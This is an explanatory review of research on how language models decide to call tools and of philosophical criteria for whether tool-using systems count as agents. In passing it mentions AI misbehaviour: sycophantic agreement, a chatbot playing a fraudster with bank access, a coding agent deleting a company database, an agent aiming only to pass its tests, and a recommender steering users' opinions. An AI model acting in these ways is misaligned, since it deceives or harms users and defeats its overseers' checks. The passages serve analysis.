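Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, found a similar vector with a different method. They ranked a few thousand questions by how likely a model was to call a tool, then subtracted the model's average internal state for the bottom group from its average for the top group. Adding this difference to the internal state of a version of Qwen3 4B raised its tool-call rate from 7 to 82 percent, and the model still usually picked the right tool. The method worked in five models and with six tools that weren't used to find the vector.

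In Chen and colleagues' tests, Qwen3 4B rarely called a tool on trivia, arithmetic and text-manipulation questions, even though its prompt included tool descriptions and the call format. The strong tendency to call that Gong and colleagues found must therefore depend on the task, the prompt or the version of the model. Chen and colleagues also fixed each state's position along the vector at a set value, instead of shifting all the states by the same amount. This raised the call rate from 1 to 100 percent in Gemma 4 E4B, but only from 1 to 16 percent in Qwen3 4B, so the decision in Qwen3 4B depends on more than position along that vector.

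A model can also fail to call a tool that it needs. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) counted a tool as necessary if the model got a question wrong at least once in ten attempts without it. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B needed a calculator for 14 percent of the problems but called it on 49 percent. Llama 3.1 8B needed it for 41 percent but called it on 19 percent.

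The researchers then trained one classifier to read from the model's state whether a tool was necessary, and another to read whether the model would call it. Both were often accurate, but near the output the directions they used were almost at right angles, so moving a state towards "needs a tool" barely moves it towards "calls a tool". In most mismatches, the first classifier correctly identified whether a tool was needed, but the model acted otherwise. Using that classifier to force or block calls reduced mismatches on arithmetic from 41.6 to 9.4 percent for Qwen3-8B. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) also found that classifiers could read the need for a tool in six models, including when the models failed to act on it.

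Cheng and colleagues call this a gap between knowing and doing, but "knowing" may be too strong, because a classifier can pick up information that the network never uses. On arithmetic, the classifier may mostly detect how long and complicated the expression is. The result is compatible with the suppression account if the suppressing features respond much more to what the user asks for than to whether the model could answer without a tool.

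### Base models and post-trained models

Gong and colleagues tested only models already trained to use tools, so their results don't show where the mechanism comes from. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) included base models, but they studied which tool a model chooses. For each tool, they averaged the states produced by a few example requests, then matched a new request to the closest average. The table shows how often this identified the correct tool, and how often the model named it in its own output.

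| Model | Correct tool read from the state, % | Correct tool named by the model, % |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 75 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 4B, post-trained | 74 | 92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 82 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 53 | 90 |

The base models' internal states may reflect what the request is about rather than a choice of tool that the models couldn't express. A small text encoder that saw only the user's request, with no list of tools, identified the correct tool 81 percent of the time. Format was only part of the base models' problem. When the prompt supplied the beginning of the call, Qwen3 4B's base model improved from 58 to 80 percent, while Gemma's stayed below 3 percent. Wu and colleagues conclude that it "remains open" which stage of training builds the mechanism.

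*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained by reinforcement learning to call tools. Both models' internal states were broken down into one set of features, with some reserved for each model. Strengthening a single feature reserved for the trained model raised its rate of correct tool choices by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts. The feature responds mainly to the markup around tool calls.

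When Shportko and colleagues rebuilt the base model's states from its own features and those it shares with the trained model, the base model named the right tool in 6.8 percent of cases, up from zero, but never in the required format. They infer that the choice of tool lies partly in the shared features, while the exact format is specific to the trained model. But the shared features came from both models at once, so information from the trained model may explain some of the improvement. They don't claim that the base model wholly lacked the ability, and they did not search for the prompt that would best bring it out.

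Behavioural evidence from small models fits the suppression account better. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) reports that a model with 600 million parameters wrote well-formed tool calls by default, although only about 0.1 percent of its training text was in an instruction format. A related model with 1.1 billion parameters had a dedicated stage of tool training but did not write well-formed calls by default until after a short further training run. Every variant of that run taught the model the call format. The variants differed mainly in how well the model avoided calling a tool when no call was appropriate, and changing only the random seed could matter as much as changing the training text.

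Work on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, suggests what a direct comparison might find. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) located the components responsible in a post-trained model and found that the mechanism was already present in its base model. Post-training more than doubled the average effect of the ten strongest early attention heads, the parts that carry information between positions. The mechanism for tool calls may also exist before post-training, but their special markers are much rarer in ordinary text than people agreeing with each other. Researchers could test this by looking for the tool-call vector in base models that can already continue an agent's log, using whatever notation opens a command there.

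## Whether a tool-using model is an agent

A complete account of how a network produces a tool call would not settle whether the whole system is an agent in more than the engineering sense. The question is difficult partly because the word "agent" has two uses, as *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), a paper on ethics in software engineering, points out. Engineers call software agentic when it pursues goals with some autonomy, uses tools and interacts with its surroundings. In philosophy, agency is the exercise of a capacity to act, and philosophers ask whether an agent's intentions and other mental states cause what it does.

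Writers on the subject also tend to have different systems in mind. To compare their criteria, it helps to apply each one to the same three cases:

- A base model receives the opening of a detective story and continues it.
- A chatbot with a calculator receives a multiplication, calls the calculator once and reports the product.
- A coding agent receives a request to repair a program that fails in leap years. Its developers trained it on similar tasks by reinforcement learning. It reads files, edits them and runs tests for an hour, then submits its work.

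### Agency in the harness or the user

The most deflationary view is that all three cases are text prediction. The coding agent's network outputs strings, just as it would for the detective story. Other software edits the files, runs the tests and calls the network again, and a person chose the goal. *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026), which describes how engineers build these systems, attributes agentic behaviour to "an iterative control loop rather than a single inference". *Is the ‘Agent’ Paradigm a Limiting Framework* (2025) warns that calling such systems agents, though useful shorthand, can obscure the computation underneath, particularly in language models.

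This is a fair description of the network on its own, but it doesn't show that the whole system is not an agent. A warehouse manager who works entirely by email also produces only text, but still runs the warehouse. The loop can't be the whole explanation either. In METR's tests, GPT-3 and o3 both ran in a loop with tools, but GPT-3 completed none of the longer software tasks and o3 completed most of them. A person supplied the goal, but that doesn't settle whether the system is an agent, since employees get many of their goals from employers. In the leap-year case, the user only named a fault, and the model chose which files to read and whether to change the program or the test.

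The natural fallback is to treat the network and harness together as the agent. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) takes this approach and defines agentic systems by four properties. They persist over time and accumulate experience, decide when to act instead of only responding to requests, pursue goals that may be vague or conflicting, and work in open environments, where no complete model of the task exists in advance and the system has to interpret what it finds. The base model and the chatbot with a calculator clearly fall short. The coding agent pursues a vague goal in an open environment and persists for the length of the task, but it starts work only when someone asks.

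### What the training objective describes

The journalist Kelsey Piper argued in the magazine *The Argument* that AIs are more than next-token predictors, partly because developers also fine-tune them and train them on human feedback. Commenters objected that these are extra layers on a machine that basically runs on next-token prediction. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, responds to this exchange with a different argument. He thinks that the phrase confuses the process that shaped a system with what the finished system does, and that the same confusion would make humans "just" predictors too. He compares the two at four levels:

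| Level | Humans | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What designed the learner | evolution, which favours survival and reproduction | companies that want a profitable product |
| How it learns | largely by predicting the next sensory input | largely by predicting the next token |
| What the learning produces | a model of the world | probably a model of the world |
| How the brain or network implements it | for example, ring-like patterns in cells that track location | for example, helices that track position in a line of text |

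A child learns to add partly because addition predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". Once she has learned, she adds without thinking about the teacher's next word or about reproduction, even though her brain evolved through selection for reproductive success.

Alexander's evidence about language models comes from Anthropic's research on how Claude predicts line breaks. To predict them, the network must track how many characters the current line contains. A separate internal feature for each possible count would take up too much of the network's capacity, while a single number that rises with the count would be too imprecise. The network instead represents the count as a position on a helix in six dimensions and compares it with the line width by rotating such curves. A line break is a token, so this is next-token prediction, but the network does not do it by looking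 up which token usually follows the last one.

The comparison with humans is looser than the table suggests. Alexander relies on predictive coding, a theory of the brain, and calls the resemblance very close but not exact. A child constantly predicts the results of her own movements, whereas a base model learns from records of what other people wrote and did, and the self-delusion argument rests on this difference.

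Some readers also objected that prediction leaves out why a speaker wants to say something, or that people evaluate a sentence before they say it. Another said the difference is in who initiates, since people prompt AIs and not the other way around. Others argued about models that lost track of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes 255 moves with eight disks. Those failures are evidence about reliability over many steps, and have little bearing on whether the training objective limits what a system can be. Probably the fairest reading, from one reader, is that the essay doesn't show that language models think, only that "it's just a next-token predictor" is no reason to deny that they do.

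For the same reason, the argument can't separate the three cases. It applies equally well to the base model and the coding agent. But it does mean that anyone who denies that the coding agent is an agent has to say what it lacks.

### Playing a part

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) write in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a dialogue agent acts, "but it doesn't act *for itself*". They build on the simulator thesis, which separates the network from the characters in its text. If a base model's prompt sets up a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant, the model continues the assistant's lines. The resulting chatbot can play a character with beliefs and goals, but the underlying simulator has neither.

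They support this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions about the object, then gives up and asks for the answer. The chatbot names an object that fits all its replies. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits. A person who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one each time, so the chatbot apparently never chose one.

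In a footnote, Shanahan and colleagues add that a chatbot can easily be made to stick to one object, for instance by letting it record its choice in notes hidden from the user. The network stays the same but now has the notes in its context. Likewise, a coding agent that writes a plan to a file and rereads it can keep to the plan for hours, even though its network starts afresh at every call. A system can therefore get some of the constancy we expect of an agent from its harness.

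Tool use also complicates the idea of role play. If a chatbot that plays a fraudster has access to a bank account, the victim loses real money. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between playing an agent and being one then "starts to look a little moot". They also limit their claim to base models. Reinforcement learning, they say, has an unclear effect on the metaphor and may begin to break down the separation between simulator and character. Role play describes the base model well, but it is much less certain that it describes the coding agent, because training rewarded that agent for repairing programs, whether or not its text resembled what a programmer would write.

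### Agency by degrees

Leonard Dung, a philosopher, rejects the idea that agency is a single property. Dung (2024), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, gives each system a profile along five dimensions:

- *Goal-directedness*, in its minimal form, means that attributing goals to a system helps to predict or explain what it does. A chess program that seems to be after the opponent's queen has it.
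- *Autonomy* means being able to start acting without someone's deliberate prompt. Higher degrees require learning from the world instead of relying on built-in knowledge.
- *Efficacy* means affecting the world without a person in between.
- *Planning* requires a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, the value an action has because of what it makes possible later.
- *Intentionality* means acting for reasons. For this, Dung looks for beliefs and an ability to reflect on one's reasons and revise them.

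Goal-directedness is the basis for the rest, and a system with none is not an agent at all. Dung thinks a pocket calculator has none, because it doesn't keep seeking or maintaining any state. He thinks a large base model does have some, because the best way to predict its behavior is to attribute to it the goal of predicting text accurately. These two verdicts are hard to reconcile. We can also predict a calculator's output very well by assuming that it aims at the right answer. And a base model doesn't obviously seek or maintain anything. If someone inserts nonsense into its detective story, it predicts what would follow the nonsense.

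According to Dung, language models without additions have that minimal goal but lack autonomy and efficacy. A calculator doesn't give the chatbot efficacy, because calculating a product changes nothing outside the conversation. File access does give the coding agent some efficacy, and Dung expects reinforcement learning to produce at least minimal planning. As for autonomy, Dung notes that ChatGPT acts only after someone prompts it, and the same is true of the coding agent. But a developer could have the harness prompt the agent every hour to look for bugs. The agent would then start without anyone prompting it, although the network would be the same.

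Similarly, Dung accepts that a person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, has diminished agency because they lack efficacy, even if they score high on every other dimension. A system can therefore gain or lose agency through efficacy alone, without any change to its mind or weights. Intentionality is the hardest dimension to judge. A coding agent can write out its reasons and revise them, but those reasons may not drive what it does. In one critical test of ReAct prompting, the content of a model's thoughts did not improve its performance.

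Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use four scales from 0 to 5 and do not require mental states like those of humans. They scored four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
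| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

At autonomy level 2, a system can do a range of tasks while a person stands ready to take over. At level 3, it does most tasks independently but needs a person for critical decisions. At goal complexity level 3, a system can break a complex goal into subgoals, and at level 4 it can balance and order many subgoals.

The chatbot and the tool user differ by one point on each of three scales, which looks like a difference of degree, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tools because the tool user, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is also a stronger model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel attribute its higher goal complexity to better reasoning. Tools account most clearly for the extra point of efficacy, which is scored on both how much a system can change its environment and what kind of environment it is. The environment can be simulated, "mediated" (a person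 has to turn the output into real effects) or physical. A coding agent that deletes a company's database fits none of these, because the database is real but not a tangible object, and no person has to act on the agent's output, so the scale probably understates such an agent's efficacy.

### Learning from consequences

AlphaGo scores below ChatGPT-3.5 on three of those four scales, but a criterion based on training would put AlphaGo first. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and that systems trained by supervised learning are not. Both kinds learn to give particular outputs in response to particular inputs, which satisfies an older criterion from the philosopher Fred Dretske. But only reinforcement learning is sensitive to what an output makes possible later. Butlin describes the systems it produces as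 exploiting the effects of their outputs on later inputs to do well over a whole episode.

By this criterion the base model is not an agent, because pretraining doesn't reward any token for what it leads to. The coding agent is one, since training reinforces opening the right file only because doing so helps to produce a repair. For the chatbot, the answer depends on how it learned to use the calculator. The GSM8K models of 2021 learned by copying calculator annotations from written solutions, so they are not agents. The models in *ToRL* learned to run Python because the results led to correct final answers, so they are. The criterion can therefore classify two chatbots differently even if they have the same tool and behave in much the same way.

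Butlin's criterion makes agency depend on how a system was trained, which many people will find odd. It seems odder still now that developers pretrain base models on trajectories from agents trained with reinforcement learning. A model that imitates such an agent closely enough will open the same files in the same order, but by Butlin's criterion only the original is an agent. One possible defence is that what a behaviour is for depends on how it came about. For example, a rock that happens to fit a pipe can stop the water without being there for that purpose.

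*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system whose policy would change if its actions had different effects, a property that researchers can test by experiment. A rock that happens to be the right size to reduce the flow of water through a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. Its chance of cheese if it heads right is

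$$0.75\times 0.9+0.25\times 0.1=0.70$$

and 0.30 if it heads left. Suppose the ice gets worse and the mouse now moves as intended only 25 percent of the time. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn this will head left. An experimenter who sees the switch has evidence that the mouse went right because of where that would take it.

The same method can separate a goal from a means. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop responding to changes in the ice, which shows that position was only a means to the cheese. Researchers could in principle apply this method to the coding agent. If the agent stopped trying to make the program work once the test results no longer depended on whether it worked, its goal was to pass the tests.

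Kenton and colleagues conclude that the process of reinforcement learning is an agent but that the policy it produces generally is not. Once training ends, the weights are frozen, so the policy would behave the same way even if its actions began to have different effects. Similarly, if someone replaces a thermostat's heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. The thermostat together with its designers would count as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known it would control a cooler.

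Language models complicate this verdict because they can respond to new information in their context while their weights stay the same. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because people adapt when told that their actions now have different consequences. A developer can similarly tell a coding agent that saving a file in this project now publishes it immediately, and an agent that then edits a copy has adapted to the change. The evidence on how reliably models adapt this way is mixed. Post-trained models revised their code after a failed test about twice as often as their base models, but the small Gemma model in the slot-machine experiments kept repeating a familiar action whatever the reward, much as the thermostat would.

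A coding agent mid-run therefore meets the criterion to some extent, though its frozen weights alone do not. The chatbot meets it very slightly if it does the calculation itself after being told that the calculator is broken. The base model's story has no effects that anyone could change. The answer depends on where one draws the boundary of the system, which the definition doesn't specify. Kenton and colleagues similarly note that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the analyst includes.

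### Goals and learning from within

Other writers require an agent to do more than adapt its means. According to *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024), any autonomous system pursues the goals it starts with, but an agent also develops new goals, aims or plans along the way. The coding agent may decide to reproduce the leap-year bug first and write a test for it, though the user asked for neither. It meets this definition if such subgoals count as new goals. If a new goal must be more than a step towards the original one, a repair finished in an hour gives little evidence that the coding agent develops any.

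Xing, Deng and Hou (2026), in *Critique of Agent Model*, set the strictest standard. They examine a system's goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning. They call a system *agentic* if engineers supply its competence through external workflows, and *agentive* if these structures are internal and its competence arises from them. Downes (2026) quotes their requirement that learning be "continuous and endogenous", which means the system would update its own weights from what happens when people use it and from experiences it simulates for itself. None of the three cases qualifies as agentive. The coding agent's weights don't change while it works, its goal comes from the user, and the harness manages its memory.

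In *Critique of Agent Model*, Xing and colleagues identify real limitations, but their line between inside and outside the model is less firm than it looks. Developers keep moving functions from the harness into the weights. LaMDA learned to choose whether to address the user or the toolset, and post-training has made later models much better at recognising when to submit their work. A summary on the paper's page even describes the aim as models that can "harness themselves". If training can transfer these functions one at a time, a system would become an agent gradually. People also depend on outside structures such as calendars and deadlines, and someone with severe amnesia can still act, though they may be unable to learn new facts. The five requirements seem to describe full autonomy better than they mark where agency begins.

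### The three cases compared

The table applies each criterion to the three cases. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored comparable systems themselves, and Kenton and colleagues judged trained policies in general. Most other entries apply a published definition to cases its authors did not discuss. The last column lists what would change each verdict.

| Criterion | Base model | Chatbot with calculator | Coding agent | Sensitive to |
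|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: tools that perceive or act | no | arguably no | yes | tools |
| *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems*: an iterative control loop | no | barely, with one call | yes | loop |
| *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*: four properties | no | no | mostly, within one task | tools, loop |
| Shanahan and colleagues: acting for itself | no | no, if built on a base model | unclear | training |
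| Dung: five dimensions | minimal goal-directedness | much the same | also efficacy and planning | tools, loop, training |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: four scales | below a chatbot | close to ChatGPT-3.5 | at least Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | tools, loop |
| Butlin: learning from the later effects of outputs | no | only if rewards taught it to call | yes | training |
| Kenton and colleagues: adapting if actions had other effects | no | barely | weights alone, no; during a run, partly | loop, training |
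| *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*: developing new goals | no | no | yes, if subgoals count | loop |
| Xing and colleagues: internal goals and learning | no | no | no | training |

Changing one part of a system at a time shows what each account of agency depends on. Suppose a developer replaces the chatbot's calculator with an email account and leaves the weights unchanged. The system becomes an agent by Wang and colleagues' definition, and its efficacy rises on both sets of scales. Its status under Butlin's criterion stays the same because the network has the same history.

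Suppose that the coding agent keeps its tools but has to write one program without seeing any results, as Codex did in *PAL*. It can still follow instructions about its actions, but it no longer has a control loop and can't adapt to their effects. It still has the tools that Wang and colleagues require, because it can change files.

Finally, suppose the developer keeps the tools and the loop but trains the network by imitation instead of reinforcement learning. Butlin's verdict changes from yes to no. The training process also becomes less of an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition, because if a command began to have a different effect, retraining with rewards would change the network's behaviour, while retraining on the old records would reproduce the old behaviour. Dung's verdict on planning might not change, because he accepts evidence from behaviour as well as from training.

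Tool-using systems differ in kind from text-only chatbots only if some tool-using system meets a condition that no text-only chatbot could meet. Dung's efficacy is such a condition, since a text-only chatbot can achieve things only through a reader. But the condition is modest, because a thermostat that switches on a heater arguably meets it too, and it applies to the network and harness together.

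A model can meet the more demanding criteria without using tools. A chatbot would meet Butlin's condition if developers used reinforcement learning to train it over long conversations, in which each reply affects what the user writes next. Kenton and colleagues describe a recommender system that chooses content to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of its users. If developers built that model from past users' behaviour, the system's choices depend on how people's opinions shift after they see what it recommends. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the system may then be steering those opinions towards a goal, even though it only recommends content.
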